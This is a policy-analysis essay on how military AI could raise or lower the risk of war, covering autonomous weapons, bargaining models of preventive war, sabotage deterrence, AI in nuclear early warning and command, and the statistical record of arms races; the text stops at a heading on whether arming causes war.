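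Armed conflict differs from automated trading in ways that both raise and lower the risk of runaway escalation. An exchange has an authority that can halt trading for everyone, and Altmann and Sauer point out that international politics has none. An exchange can also cancel mistaken trades, whereas the sinking of a ship can't be undone. On the other hand, trading programs deal with one another constantly, while a commander can order drones to hold their fire by default. Machines may react in milliseconds, but fleets and armies still take hours or days to move, so governments would usually have time to decide whether to continue after an accidental clash destroyed some drones. This delay is the strongest argument against the idea that machines could start a war by themselves, though it is weaker if each government's sensors record that the other side fired first.

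Armed forces also have their own reasons for caution. Altmann and Sauer acknowledge that autonomous weapons could destroy friendly forces before anyone could intervene, which encourages commanders to keep people involved. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that leaders dislike limiting their options over escalation. Competition could weaken that caution. In 2016 Robert Work, then US deputy defense secretary, said the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things that happen faster than people can react, such as cyberwarfare. But he conceded that a rival more willing to delegate might force the United States to reconsider.

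A useful test would pit separately built systems from different countries against one another and count unintended engagements. It is harder to find out how often people stop the fighting once they regain control, but real incidents would show this. The same article proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, through which states would share information about such deployments. The agreement could provide some of this evidence as well as reduce the danger.

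### Fewer soldiers at risk

Governments, especially democratic ones, hesitate to use force partly because voters may punish them for soldiers' deaths. Weapons without crews reduce that political risk. If governments then use force more often, there are more chances for a crisis to grow into a large war.

The premise that machines will replace soldiers is fairly secure. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) says the goal of new autonomous weapons is to remove people from the battlefield en masse, and gives the Pentagon's Replicator programme as an example. Altmann and Sauer quote Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, who said that drones "make it easier for States to deploy deadly and targeted force" abroad. *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a 2025 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, predicts that moral as well as political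 resistance will fall.

In the $100 example, if the cost of war drops from $20 to $5 for each side, war is worth $45 to each. The bargaining range narrows from $30–$70 to $45–$55. The two sides can still reach a deal, but a smaller mistake about the rival's strength is enough to prevent one.

A counterargument is that an attack on a machine is easier to leave unanswered. A state can shoot down a drone to protest a patrol, and the drone's owner has no dead crew to avenge. Uncrewed weapons might therefore cause more clashes while making each one less likely to escalate. Researchers have begun to test this possibility in experiments. The argument that uncrewed weapons make states more willing to use force also applies better to raids and patrols than to a war between major powers, which could destroy cities even if drones replaced soldiers. A government could still end up in such a war after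 starting what it thought was a low-risk operation.

Comparing how often states retaliate for lost drones and for lost pilots would help test the argument, but the raw figures could mislead because governments may send drones on missions they consider too dangerous for a pilot, or not important enough to risk one. A fair comparison needs similar missions against similar opponents. It should also count the operations that governments would never have attempted with a crew, since those would increase if the argument is right.

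### Power shifts and preventive attack

A state that expects AI to give its rival a large military advantage may want to fight while it can still win. The rival is weak for now and should be willing to make concessions to avoid this. Fearon argues that concessions may not prevent war, because the rival cannot bind itself to keep making them once it is strong.

Suppose a territory yields $100 a year for two years. State B is stronger now, but State A is about to field a much better AI system. A war costs each side $20, and the winner takes all the income from then on. State A would have a 30% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance next year.

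- If B attacks now, it has a 70% chance of winning $200 in income, so war is worth 0.7 × 200 − 20 = $120.
- If B waits, a war next year is worth 0.2 × 100 − 20 = $0. A can then demand all of next year's income, and B will gain nothing by resisting.
- The most A can offer this year is the whole $100. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 + 0 = $100 to B.

B does better by attacking. Yet a different deal would suit both sides. If they agreed that B would get $65 in each year, B would have $130 instead of the $120 it expects from war. A would have $70, and it can expect only 0.3 × 200 − 20 = $40 from war. The deal fails because nobody can force A to keep its promise in the second year. Changing one assumption at a time shows what the result depends on:

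| Assumption | War now is worth to B | Peace is worth to B, at most |
|---|---|---|
| A's chance rises from 30% to 80% | $120 | $100 |
| A's chance stays at 30% | $120 | $150 |
| B thinks the rise to 80% is only 50% likely | $120 | $125 |
| War costs B $50 instead of $20 | $90 | $100 |

B gains by attacking only in the first row. With the original costs, the deal fails once A's expected chance of winning next year passes 60%.

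Fearon gives the condition for a contest with no fixed end. B attacks if:

δp₂ − p₁ > c(B) × (1 − δ)²

p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after the shift, c(B) is B's cost of war as a share of one period's prize, and δ is how much a state values the next period relative to the present one. If δ is 0.9 and the other figures stay the same, the left side is 0.42 and the right side is 0.002, so B attacks. A sudden shift is especially dangerous because A can compensate B only with what is available to divide before the shift. If AI changes the military balance slowly, A has many periods to make concessions.

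In this model, B fears the peace terms it would have to accept later, not a later attack by A. German leaders in 1914 similarly worried about the growth of Russian power. Fearon concludes that this made Berlin more willing to risk war but doubts that it caused the war by itself. Powell (2006) finds the same basic mechanism in preventive wars and in attacks that seek a first-strike advantage.

The argument applies to AI only if leaders foresee a large shift in power and believe that war would prevent it. Both conditions are doubtful, because nobody knows in advance how much a new AI system will change the odds in battle, and a defeated rival may still have copies of its software. Records of crisis meetings would be good evidence for the argument if they showed that leaders considered attacking because a rival's AI was about to make it too strong. The argument would lose support if states repeatedly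 negotiated instead of attacking when rivals pulled far ahead.

### Sabotage as deterrence

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose that states could stop a dangerous power shift without a full war. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy. A state that tried to dominate others through AI would face sabotage by its rivals, from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They argue that AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage, so a bid for dominance would fail and states have reason not to make one. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position.

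*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes increasingly severe ways a state could sabotage a rival's AI project. The state could start with cyberattacks or by corrupting an AI model, and in extreme cases could destroy data centres or the supply chain for AI chips. If the threat of sabotage were convincing enough, states might limit their own projects and nobody would have to carry it out.

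The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on timing. A government can usually tell that a nuclear attack has happened before it retaliates. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so it depends on a guess about how close a secret project is. A state that guesses wrong may strike too early, possibly attacking a civilian company, or wait too long to stop the project. Bombing a data centre on a rival's territory could also start the conventional war that the threat of sabotage was supposed to prevent.

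*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) treats the scheme as a prominent example of arms control for military AI. But a threat restrains a rival only if the rival knows what would trigger it. "A bid for dominance" is a vague trigger and would not cover an army that improved its drones through hundreds of small software updates.

It would be evidence for the proposal if a leading state slowed a large project, or opened it to inspectors, out of fear of sabotage, and evidence against it if sabotage led to armed retaliation. Peace by itself would show little, because rivals might have left a project alone only because they did not know about it, were too weak to act or did not care.

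### Hidden capabilities

Bargaining also fails if both sides are too optimistic. In the $100 example, suppose each state believes it has a 75% chance of winning. War then seems worth 0.75 × 100 − 20 = $55 to each, and no division of $100 can give both $55.

AI could make such disagreements more common, because how well a weapon fights would depend partly on its software, which inspectors would struggle to verify. A government could demonstrate its best software to prove its strength, but its rival may learn from the demonstration how to defeat the software, as it may from an inspection.

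Japan faced this problem in 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff estimated a 50% chance of victory if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. According to Fearon, Japan could not just announce these advantages, because Russia would have had no reason to believe the claim, and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined the plan. Russia refused to compromise, and Japan went to war.

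States may also misjudge systems they know well. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* describes an early hype period when people think a new technology works better than it does. During that period, two armies could each overrate their own drones, even if neither had any secrets.

Yet uncertainty can make leaders cautious. If each side fears hidden strengths in the other and puts its own chance of winning at 40%, war seems worth only $20 to each, and the bargaining range widens to $20–$80. Fearon also offers a reason to doubt that secret capabilities often cause wars. If they did, leaders who saw a rival refuse to back down should sometimes conclude that the rival was stronger than they had thought, and Fearon knew of no clear case of this happening.

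Each government's pre-war estimate of its own chance of winning would test the argument. It predicts that the two estimates add up to well over 100% and that ignorance of the other side's AI explains much of the excess. Knowing a rival's strength helps two states settle a dispute, but in the race models, knowing that the rival is close behind can lead a state to neglect safety.

### How AI could make war less likely

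If mistaken estimates cause some wars, better information should prevent some. Decision-support systems such as Maven could give leaders a clearer picture of a rival's forces. If Russian leaders had assessed Japan's army accurately in 1904, they might have conceded more in negotiations.

But a system that informs only one government can widen the gap between the two sides' estimates. Japan's superior intelligence was part of the reason the two sides disagreed. Information also does not solve a commitment problem. In the two-year example, B attacks even though both states know every figure.

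AI could also reduce the risk of war more directly by improving warning systems. A warning system can mistake a seagull for an enemy aircraft or an aircraft for a seagull, and Schelling observed that money and ingenuity can reduce both errors. AI that did so would slow the spiral in which frightened states accept more false alarms. Schelling also found that a state can gain from becoming less able to surprise its enemy, and might even pay to improve the enemy's warning system. The benefit depends on whether AI can reduce both kinds of error under realistic attempts at deception, rather than reducing one by increasing the other.

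Stronger defences would help too. If a state had a 40% chance of winning when it attacked and a 60% chance when it defended, the bargaining range in the $100 example would widen from $30–$70 to $20–$80. Cheap autonomous weapons could have this effect if they sank invasion fleets more easily than they protected them. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to favour the attacker, but they acknowledge that it is not yet clear whether drones will beat countermeasures such as jammers, lasers and nets. Exercises that measured the value of striking first would also provide evidence on whether autonomous weapons favour the defender.

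The Belfer Center suggests that autonomous weapons could also deter attacks. They let a state use force precisely and at low cost, which makes its threats more credible without a large mobilisation. An aggressor who expects a fast and accurate response may not attack, and a defender who need not mobilise avoids a step that could alarm its neighbours. More credible threats would also help a state bully a neighbour into giving up territory. If the main effect is deterrence, states that acquire these weapons should face fewer attacks without making more demands of their own.

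## Strategic arguments about AI and nuclear weapons

AI could undermine second-strike capability by making hidden nuclear weapons easier to find. It could also lead a government to launch by mistake, because of a false warning, bad advice or an automated system.

Analysts disagree about how far AI has already entered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, wrote that he saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to build AI directly into these systems. Daryl Kimball wrote in the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the American, Chinese and Russian militaries were racing to do so. Some of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since software that sorts satellite images can help nuclear planners without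 being part of a nuclear system.

The risk depends heavily on what the software is used for. US doctrine divides nuclear command and control into five functions: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, managing the forces and directing them. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear specialist Austin Long considers managing the forces the safest place for AI, because predicting when a part will fail is much the same task for a missile as for a civilian machine. He also considers planning one of the safer uses. The riskiest uses are in decision-making and in directing an attack already under way, where software might reassign targets after a missile failed at launch.

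### Early warning

The United States watches for missiles with radar and with infrared sensors, which detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust. Software already processes much of this data. Long thinks AI could compare a suspected launch with past ones and also quickly add intelligence about the rival, such as whether it has put its forces on alert. AI might raise false alarms of its own, but Long thinks this risk is modest compared with that of today's semi-automated system.

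A harder problem is the lack of data on real nuclear attacks. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that developers would have to train the software on simulated attacks. The software could then fail in conditions the simulations left out. A rival or a third party might also hack the system or feed it false signals.

The best-known false alarm came from a much simpler computer system. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow when a satellite signalled a missile launch from Montana, and then four more. Petrov had about ten minutes to judge whether the attack was real. Five missiles were far fewer than he had learned to expect in an American attack, and ground radar showed nothing, so he reported a false alarm.

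Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, concluded that sunlight probably caused the false alarm. The satellite viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, which was supposed to reduce background light. But near the autumn equinox, the sun, the missile fields and the satellite could line up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensors, producing a signal that resembled rocket exhaust. The Soviet Union later changed the software and added a satellite that viewed the same fields from a very different angle, so that at least one satellite would always be free of reflections.

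The incident may not have come as close to war as the popular story suggests. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) presents it as a narrow escape, but notes that the alerts went to the Soviet General Staff automatically, whatever Petrov decided. Podvig has argued that nobody would have launched on that evidence, and *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) also reports this view. At least three levels of command stood above Petrov's centre, and Soviet forces were organised to absorb an attack and then retaliate. Even if every level had believed the alarm, the leadership would at most have issued a preliminary order to ready the forces, and would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching. On this account, the policy of waiting did at least as much to prevent nuclear war as Petrov's good judgment.

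Better software would not make every alarm trustworthy, because nuclear attacks are so rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack is under way in 1 of every 100,000 periods. The warning system detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm in 1 of every 10,000 periods without one. Over 10 million periods, there would be 100 attacks, and the system would raise 99 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones. Only about 9% of alarms (99 of 1,099) would signal a real attack.

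Now suppose that AI cuts false alarms tenfold, leaving about 100 false alarms and 99 true ones. An alarm would then mean an attack about half the time. False alarms would be rarer, but each would be more believable. An officer who knew this would have much less reason to wait than one who knew that ten alarms in eleven were false.

A tenfold drop in false alarms reduces the number of mistaken launches unless leaders become more than ten times as likely to act on each false alarm. If leaders went from acting on 1 in 1,000 false alarms to acting on 1 in 200, mistaken launches would fall by half, but at 1 in 50 they would double.

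The table shows how two other changes would affect the original example, again over 10 million periods.

| Change to the example | True alarms | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| False alarms fall tenfold | 99 | 100 | 50% |
| A second, independent sensor must agree | 98 | 0.1 | 99.9% |
| A crisis makes attack 100 times as likely | 9,900 | 999 | 91% |

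A second sensor helps far more than a tenfold improvement in the first. The United States already requires two kinds of sensor to confirm an attack, a rule called dual phenomenology. But the benefit depends on the sensors failing independently. If a single AI program interpreted both the satellite and the radar data, one flaw could produce a false alarm in both. If one in ten false satellite alarms also came with a false radar alarm for this reason, the 99.9% in the table would fall to about 50%. Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, raise the possibility of a similar rule for software, requiring two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. They add that wording matters too. A program that detects a missile being fueled could report "fueling" or "preparing to launch", and the data may not support the second description.

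A warning system's alarms are far more believable in a crisis, because an attack is more likely. Trusting them more is reasonable if leaders judge the danger correctly, but leaders who overestimate it will trust a false alarm that they should doubt. Software that counts a rival's heightened alert as evidence of attack could reinforce the mistake.

Competition makes these problems worse by rushing engineers. The Soviet satellites were meant to extend the warning time from about 15 minutes to 30, and the Soviet Union put them into service before they were fully ready. Rivals' newer weapons create similar pressure today. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that the fear of missing a fast or stealthy attack can drive states to adopt AI sooner and more widely. Competition also encourages secrecy. A state that discovers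 that its software mistakes clouds for missiles has good reason to hide the flaw from its rival, even if the rival's software has the same flaw and could start a war by mistake.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

AI could help an enemy find submarines and mobile missiles by learning their routines. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age*, Bracken (2026) compares the method to a car insurer's phone app, which can use a phone's location and movement to learn how a customer drives and even tell when a teenage child is driving instead. An army might similarly learn a missile unit's routines by combining drone video, satellite images and data from hacked phones. A navy could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and use software to pick out a passing submarine. A US Navy research programme, Task Force Ocean, tried to use machine learning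 to track objects at sea better than people can.

According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), an attacker needs information about an opponent's nuclear weapons that is accurate, covers the whole force and arrives in time to act on, and even a low probability that one weapon survives could deter an attack. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each missile launcher, independently of the others. Its chance of destroying them all is 90% if there are 10 launchers but only 37% if there are 100, in which case it would probably suffer at least one nuclear strike in return.

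This is roughly why SIPRI expects large and varied arsenals to stay fairly secure in the near term and smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, to become more vulnerable. The calculation would change if the chances of finding each launcher were not independent. For example, an attacker who broke into the network that directs the launchers' movements might find all 100 at once. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes a disarming strike as nearly impossible today but suggests that research done with AI could change this by the mid-2030s.

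A state can react dangerously to this prospect long before anyone can carry out such a strike. It cannot see what its rival has found with its computers, so it has to guess, and if it guesses wrong it could lose its whole deterrent. Shanahan warns that a state has more incentive to strike first when it loses confidence in its ability to retaliate. A less drastic response is to build more weapons. SIPRI thinks that China's nuclear build-up is probably due in part to worry about advanced American conventional weapons. The United States has similar fears. Su and colleagues cite a 2024 report from one of its nuclear laboratories that argued for putting missiles on trucks because AI and new sensors might expose American submarines.

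A threatened state could also adopt a launch-on-warning policy, firing its missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy warheads land. This protects the missiles but removes the delay that, according to Podvig, made the 1983 alarm survivable. AI that tracks a country's missiles could therefore make a false alarm there more dangerous, even if the country's warning system doesn't change. US officials have said that China may be moving towards such a policy, and a retired Chinese missile officer said in 2020 that China could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed. Su and colleagues note that nobody has yet directly linked AI to these changes.

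The strongest case against this worry comes from Edward Geist's 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*, which Lin (2025), in *More Data Is Not the Answer*, reviews favourably. Geist gives two reasons why more sensors will not reveal everything. First, some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information, and working out which data to ignore requires a theory that the data cannot supply. Second, each new piece of data has to be checked against all the others, and the computing required can grow faster than anyone can add computers, so the analysis could take far too long to help plan an attack.

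Lin qualifies the second reason. It holds for the worst possible cases, which an attacker may never face. An approximate answer may also be good enough and much faster to compute. But approximation suits a conventional commander, who can tolerate missing a few tanks, better than an attacker who has to find every submarine. More capable AI would not remove the first reason either, because reasoning cannot recover a location that the sensors never recorded.

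Lin also argues that a state whose forces were being hunted would adapt. When defenders learned to shoot down ballistic missiles, states equipped the missiles with multiple warheads and devices to get past the defenses. When radar exposed bombers, air forces jammed it and flew low. A state can also test decoys against a simulated attack on its own forces, while the attacker has to plan without knowing how those decoys work. Geist expects AI to help the hiding side more than the searching side. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* repeats Geist's phrase for this possibility, a "fog of war machine".

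An American general predicted in 1996 that by about now the United States would be able to find and target anything that moves on the Earth's surface. Yet in the 2026 war with Iran, American drones were still searching for hidden launchers. This supports Geist but does not settle the matter, because submarines and trucks are different targets and small arsenals leave little room for error. Much depends on whether nuclear forces can stay hidden. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy argued that AI cannot give any country total dominance while its rivals can still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

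Competition adds to the danger even if nobody wants to threaten nuclear forces. A navy that builds an underwater sensor network to protect its aircraft carriers from attack submarines will also detect missile submarines, and a rival cannot verify that the network's operators ignore its missile submarines. Each side then gets better at hiding or searching in response to the other. When searching seems to be ahead, the side that is behind has reason to worry about how long its deterrent will last.

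### Advice to leaders

Presidents have used decision aids since the beginning of the nuclear age. The American aid is the Nuclear Decision Handbook, or Black Book, a binder of reference material for choices a president may have to make in minutes. Long imagines how AI could replace it one step at a time. Designers could first put the same pages on a tablet, then add links to databases, then a feature that supplies information the president seems to be looking for, and finally recommendations with the pros and cons of each option. Each step looks reasonable but probably adds some risk, and nobody yet understands well how advanced AI affects human judgment.

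Shanahan worries more about AI that the president never sees. Suppose an intelligence analyst uses a language model to summarise reports about a rival's troop movements. A colleague puts the summary into a broader assessment, which shapes the options that reach the president. If the model left out a detail that made the movements look defensive, the people considering those options may not know that AI was involved, let alone that it made a mistake. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems, and many other networks feed into them. Shanahan wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options.

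SIPRI distinguishes between predictions based on physics, such as where a missile will land, and judgments about a rival's intentions. AI may be excellent at the first and unreliable at the second, but present both on the same screen with the same apparent confidence. A country's command arrangements also matter. In the United States, Russia and France, one leader can order a nuclear strike, so only that person has to believe a misleading recommendation. Where a group has to agree, more people can object.

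Time pressure makes errors harder to catch. A participant at the Federation of American Scientists' roundtable argued that delay can calm a crisis by giving diplomats and officials time to talk. The Arms Control Association warns that commanders in a hurry may choose from options generated by an algorithm and overlook a creative solution that is not among them.

AI could also give leaders more time to decide. Suppose a missile will land 20 minutes after sensors detect it, and officers need 10 minutes to confirm the attack. The leader then has 10 minutes to decide. If AI cuts confirmation to 4 minutes, the leader has 16. But if the rival then fields a missile that sensors detect only 8 minutes before it lands, the leader has 4 minutes, fewer than the original 10.

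When rival states are close together, they have even less time to assess an attack. During the May 2025 conflict between India and Pakistan, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-assisted guidance. One strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. An adviser to Pakistan's prime minister later said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Su and colleagues see this as a strong incentive for Pakistan to use more AI in its response. Competition adds to the risk because each state can have a sensible reason to speed up its own decisions, but when both do so, they have less time to correct a mistake.

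Shanahan thinks AI could improve early warning, help inspectors verify arms-control agreements and make warheads safer and more secure. But he judges that the risks of greatly speeding up nuclear decisions, or of taking people out of them, are likely to outweigh the benefits.

Leo Keay is more hopeful about using AI before a crisis. In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for a network run by the British defence institute RUSI, Keay argues that AI will mainly change how people think about escalation. Nuclear strategists have only a few real crises and a limited number of war games to learn from. Language models can simulate a crisis hundreds of times under different conditions, which might show planners where escalation tends to get out of control and where leaders can contain it. Keay wants planners to treat the results as possibilities rather than forecasts.

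The size of such a map can mislead, however, because the model draws on the same doctrine and history in every run, so hundreds of runs are not equivalent to hundreds of independent crises. Competition could make this dangerous. If a country's planners concluded from their simulations that a limited nuclear strike would stay limited, they might be more willing to threaten one, while their rival's planners might have reached the opposite conclusion.

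### Automated launch

The Soviet Union built a partly automated system for nuclear retaliation in the 1980s. Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it, but most accounts describe a similar sequence:

- Someone activates the system, presumably during a crisis.
- Sensors look for signs that a nuclear attack has occurred.
- If they find them, the system waits for a signal from senior commanders.
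- If no signal comes, the system transfers the authority to launch to lower-ranking officers, and rockets carrying radio transmitters broadcast the order.

Depp and Scharre write that the authority passes to a relatively junior officer on duty. A person would therefore still make the last decision, but that officer would have just learned that the country's leaders are probably dead. Russian officials said in 2011 that the system was ready for combat and in 2018 that Russia had improved it.

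Perimeter was supposed to make a hasty launch less likely. A leader who fears dying in the first minutes of an attack has reason to fire on an uncertain warning. If retaliation is guaranteed anyway, the leader can wait. But an accident that caused a false sensor reading and cut communications at the same time could start a nuclear war after everyone able to stop it had lost contact.

Long attributes the Soviet choice to politics. American governments addressed the same fear by setting a clear line of succession and at times by giving commanders authority in advance. Soviet leaders had no clear succession and did not trust their officers enough to delegate. Long suggests that a similar ruler today might be tempted to let an AI imitation of his own judgment decide on nuclear retaliation after his death. Nobody knows whether such an imitation is possible or how faithful it would be.

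Some American analysts have proposed that the United States build its own version of Perimeter, the Russian system often called the "dead hand", to deal with AI, hypersonic weapons and advanced cruise missiles. They argue that faster and stealthier weapons might kill the president before any order to retaliate goes out. Depp and Scharre reject the idea. They would instead make American weapons better able to survive an attack, which reassures leaders without relying on an algorithm. Current US policy seems to rule out a dead hand, and they want the government to say so explicitly. The 2025 defence authorisation act also calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. Supporters of automation might reply that retaliation deters better when it is certain, a claim researchers have tested in a British experiment on automated nuclear threats.

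Nuclear-armed drones would raise a related problem. Launching a missile is a decision to attack, but a government could send an armed drone on patrol as a warning, without having decided to use its weapon. The government would then depend on a radio link and the drone's software to control the drone. The United States lost control of a stealth drone over Afghanistan in 2011, and Iran obtained the aircraft. Russia has described a nuclear-armed underwater drone called Poseidon, though experts disagree about how close it is to deployment.

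Fear of losing the ability to retaliate is probably the main pressure towards automation. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that states confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to use AI in dangerous ways. Competition can destroy that confidence. If a country gets better at finding a rival's missiles, or at quickly killing the rival's leaders, it may push the rival to adopt the kind of automation that the country would least like to face.

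### Which danger deserves the most attention

In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), the defence analyst P. W. Singer argues that the debate has focused on the wrong threat, because no government is likely to let a machine decide on nuclear war. Engineers have no data from nuclear wars to train it on, and an enemy could try to deceive it. Singer also argues that politicians trust their own judgment and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

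Singer expects AI to raise the risk of war through human choices. Arms racing makes governments feel less secure, deception and overconfidence lead them to misjudge one another, and faster weapons leave them less time to decide. The last point concerns hypersonic glide weapons in particular, which fly no faster than ordinary long-range missiles but use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences. Singer says this could cut the time available for a decision from 15–30 minutes to less than 10. A country with warning satellites may lose less time, because the satellites can detect the heat of the rocket that usually launches a glide weapon.

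Perimeter complicates Singer's argument because an authoritarian government did automate part of its nuclear command. But the system was meant to act only after Soviet leaders had died, so they gave up no power while alive. Perimeter therefore suggests only a narrow exception, that leaders who would never share power with a machine may still let one act after they die.

The other analysts mostly accept that machine launch is unlikely. They differ more on what to worry about instead and what to do first.

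| Source | Main concern | Proposed steps |
|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues, for SIPRI | Unreliable software, fear for second-strike forces and AI in conventional weapons | Nuclear states identify the features of AI systems that they find destabilising |
| Federation of American Scientists | Too little time for judgment and correction | Strict limits on decision tools and tests designed for nuclear uses |
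| Arms Control Association | Time pressure and automation bias | A formal commitment to human control, automatic barriers to escalation and less reliance on prompt retaliation |
| Shanahan | AI in neighbouring systems that shapes decisions unnoticed | Studies of every system that could influence a nuclear decision |
| Singer, in AI Frontiers | Arms racing, misperception and speed | Limits on hypersonic weapons and better education for leaders |
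| Keay, for RUSI | Overconfidence in simple ideas about how wars unfold | AI that explores many paths of escalation, while people keep the decisions |

Singer dismisses measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons as symbolic, while the Arms Control Association calls human control necessary but insufficient. The disagreement matters less than it seems, because a promise of human control could prevent a rare disaster but would not stop an arms race or give leaders more time to respond to an incoming missile.

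A deeper disagreement is about how much AI can influence leaders who believe they are making up their own minds. Singer doubts that leaders would follow a machine against their own judgment, while Shanahan worries that software could already have shaped that judgment. Exercises could help test these views. Organisers could put two similar groups of officials through the same crisis, giving one group briefings prepared by people and the other briefings prepared partly by AI, and plant the same error in both sets. If the group with AI-assisted briefings missed the error no more often than the other group, Shanahan's concern would look weaker, at least for errors of that kind.

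## The statistical record of past arms races

No two major powers have yet fought each other with AI weapons, but earlier arms races have known outcomes. Since the 1970s political scientists have counted how often such races ended in war, and they still disagree about what the counts mean.

Most of these studies start from a list of militarised disputes, in which one state at least threatens to use force against another. Researchers check whether both sides had been building up their forces quickly beforehand. They then compare how often disputes with and without such a build-up became wars.

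### The counts

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Of the 28 that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71. Wallace noted possible implications for SALT II, a treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arms then under debate.

In *Arms Races and Escalation* (1983), Diehl studied disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 and could not replicate the earlier finding that disputes were more likely to become wars after a mutual military build-up. Three of the 12 disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars, compared with 10 of the other 74. The difference could have been due to chance, and most of the wars had no mutual build-up before them.

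Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tested several measures of arms races on several lists of disputes and found a link between arms races and war in every combination. When Sample applied Diehl's measure to a longer list, 14 of the 53 disputes preceded by a build-up became wars, compared with 17 of the 204 without one. Newer data on strategic rivals, states whose leaders regard each other as enemies, show a similar gap. In those data, a confrontation counts as a war if it killed at least 1,000 people.

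| Data | Wars after a build-up | Wars without one | Wars expected after build-ups if they made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 7.4 |
| Diehl | 3 of 12 (25%) | 10 of 74 (14%) | 1.8 |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 6.4 |
| Newer data on rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 8.2 |

Researchers use the last column to judge whether a difference is more than luck. In Sample's data, 31 of 257 disputes (12%) became wars. If build-ups made no difference, about 6.4 of the 53 disputes that followed one would have become wars. In fact 14 did, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3 times in 10,000. In Diehl's data, the expected number was 1.8 and the actual number was 3, a gap that would arise by chance about 30% of the time.

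Diehl's result is therefore weak evidence against a link. It rests on only 12 build-ups, and two more wars among them would have made the difference statistically clear. But the odds for the larger studies look more impressive than they should, because the test treats every dispute as a separate event. The United States and Cuba alone account for seven confrontations in the newer data, and whatever kept one of them from becoming a war probably helped prevent war in the others.

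### Why the first result was so extreme

Wallace fitted a curve to each country's military spending, took the growth rate from the curve and multiplied the two rivals' rates together. The product should be high only if both are arming fast, but a lopsided build-up could also be counted as a race. Two countries that each raise spending by 10% a year score 10 × 10 = 100, while a country that raises spending by 40% a year and a rival that raises it by 3% score 120. Wallace never published the scores, and critics could not reproduce them.

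The world wars caused a larger distortion, because Wallace split each war into pairs of opposing countries. A war between two alliances of three countries each would count as nine wars, and if all six countries had been arming, as nine confirmations of the theory. Wallace even counted the Soviet Union's attack on Japan in 1945 as a separate case, although the Second World War was nearly over by then.

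Morrow's *A Twist of Truth* (1989) compared Wallace's work with two reanalyses, by Diehl and Mike Horn, that avoided this splitting. Both researchers counted an arms race only if each side's spending growth passed a threshold. Horn found that at most 9 of 15 six-year races and 6 of 13 twelve-year races ended in war. These rates, 60% and 46%, are about twice Diehl's, so the two researchers got different answers depending on how they defined a race. Morrow concluded that disputes escalate more often after an arms race, but not overwhelmingly.

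The criticisms do more to explain the size of Wallace's result than to disprove a link between arms races and war. When Sample removed the disputed pairs from the world wars, the findings barely changed. Sample also found that in many of the arms races Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending peacefully, the countries were at war with each other within five years. Under the original rule, a crisis in 1911 that ended peacefully would count as evidence against the link even if the same two countries fought in 1914.

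The later counts suggest that disputes become wars two or three times as often after a mutual build-up, rather than twenty times. About three quarters of the disputes that followed a build-up still ended without war. Wars can also start without an arms race. Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of the mathematical study of arms races, noted that historians mention one for only 10 of 84 wars between 1820 and 1929.

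### Does arming cause war?

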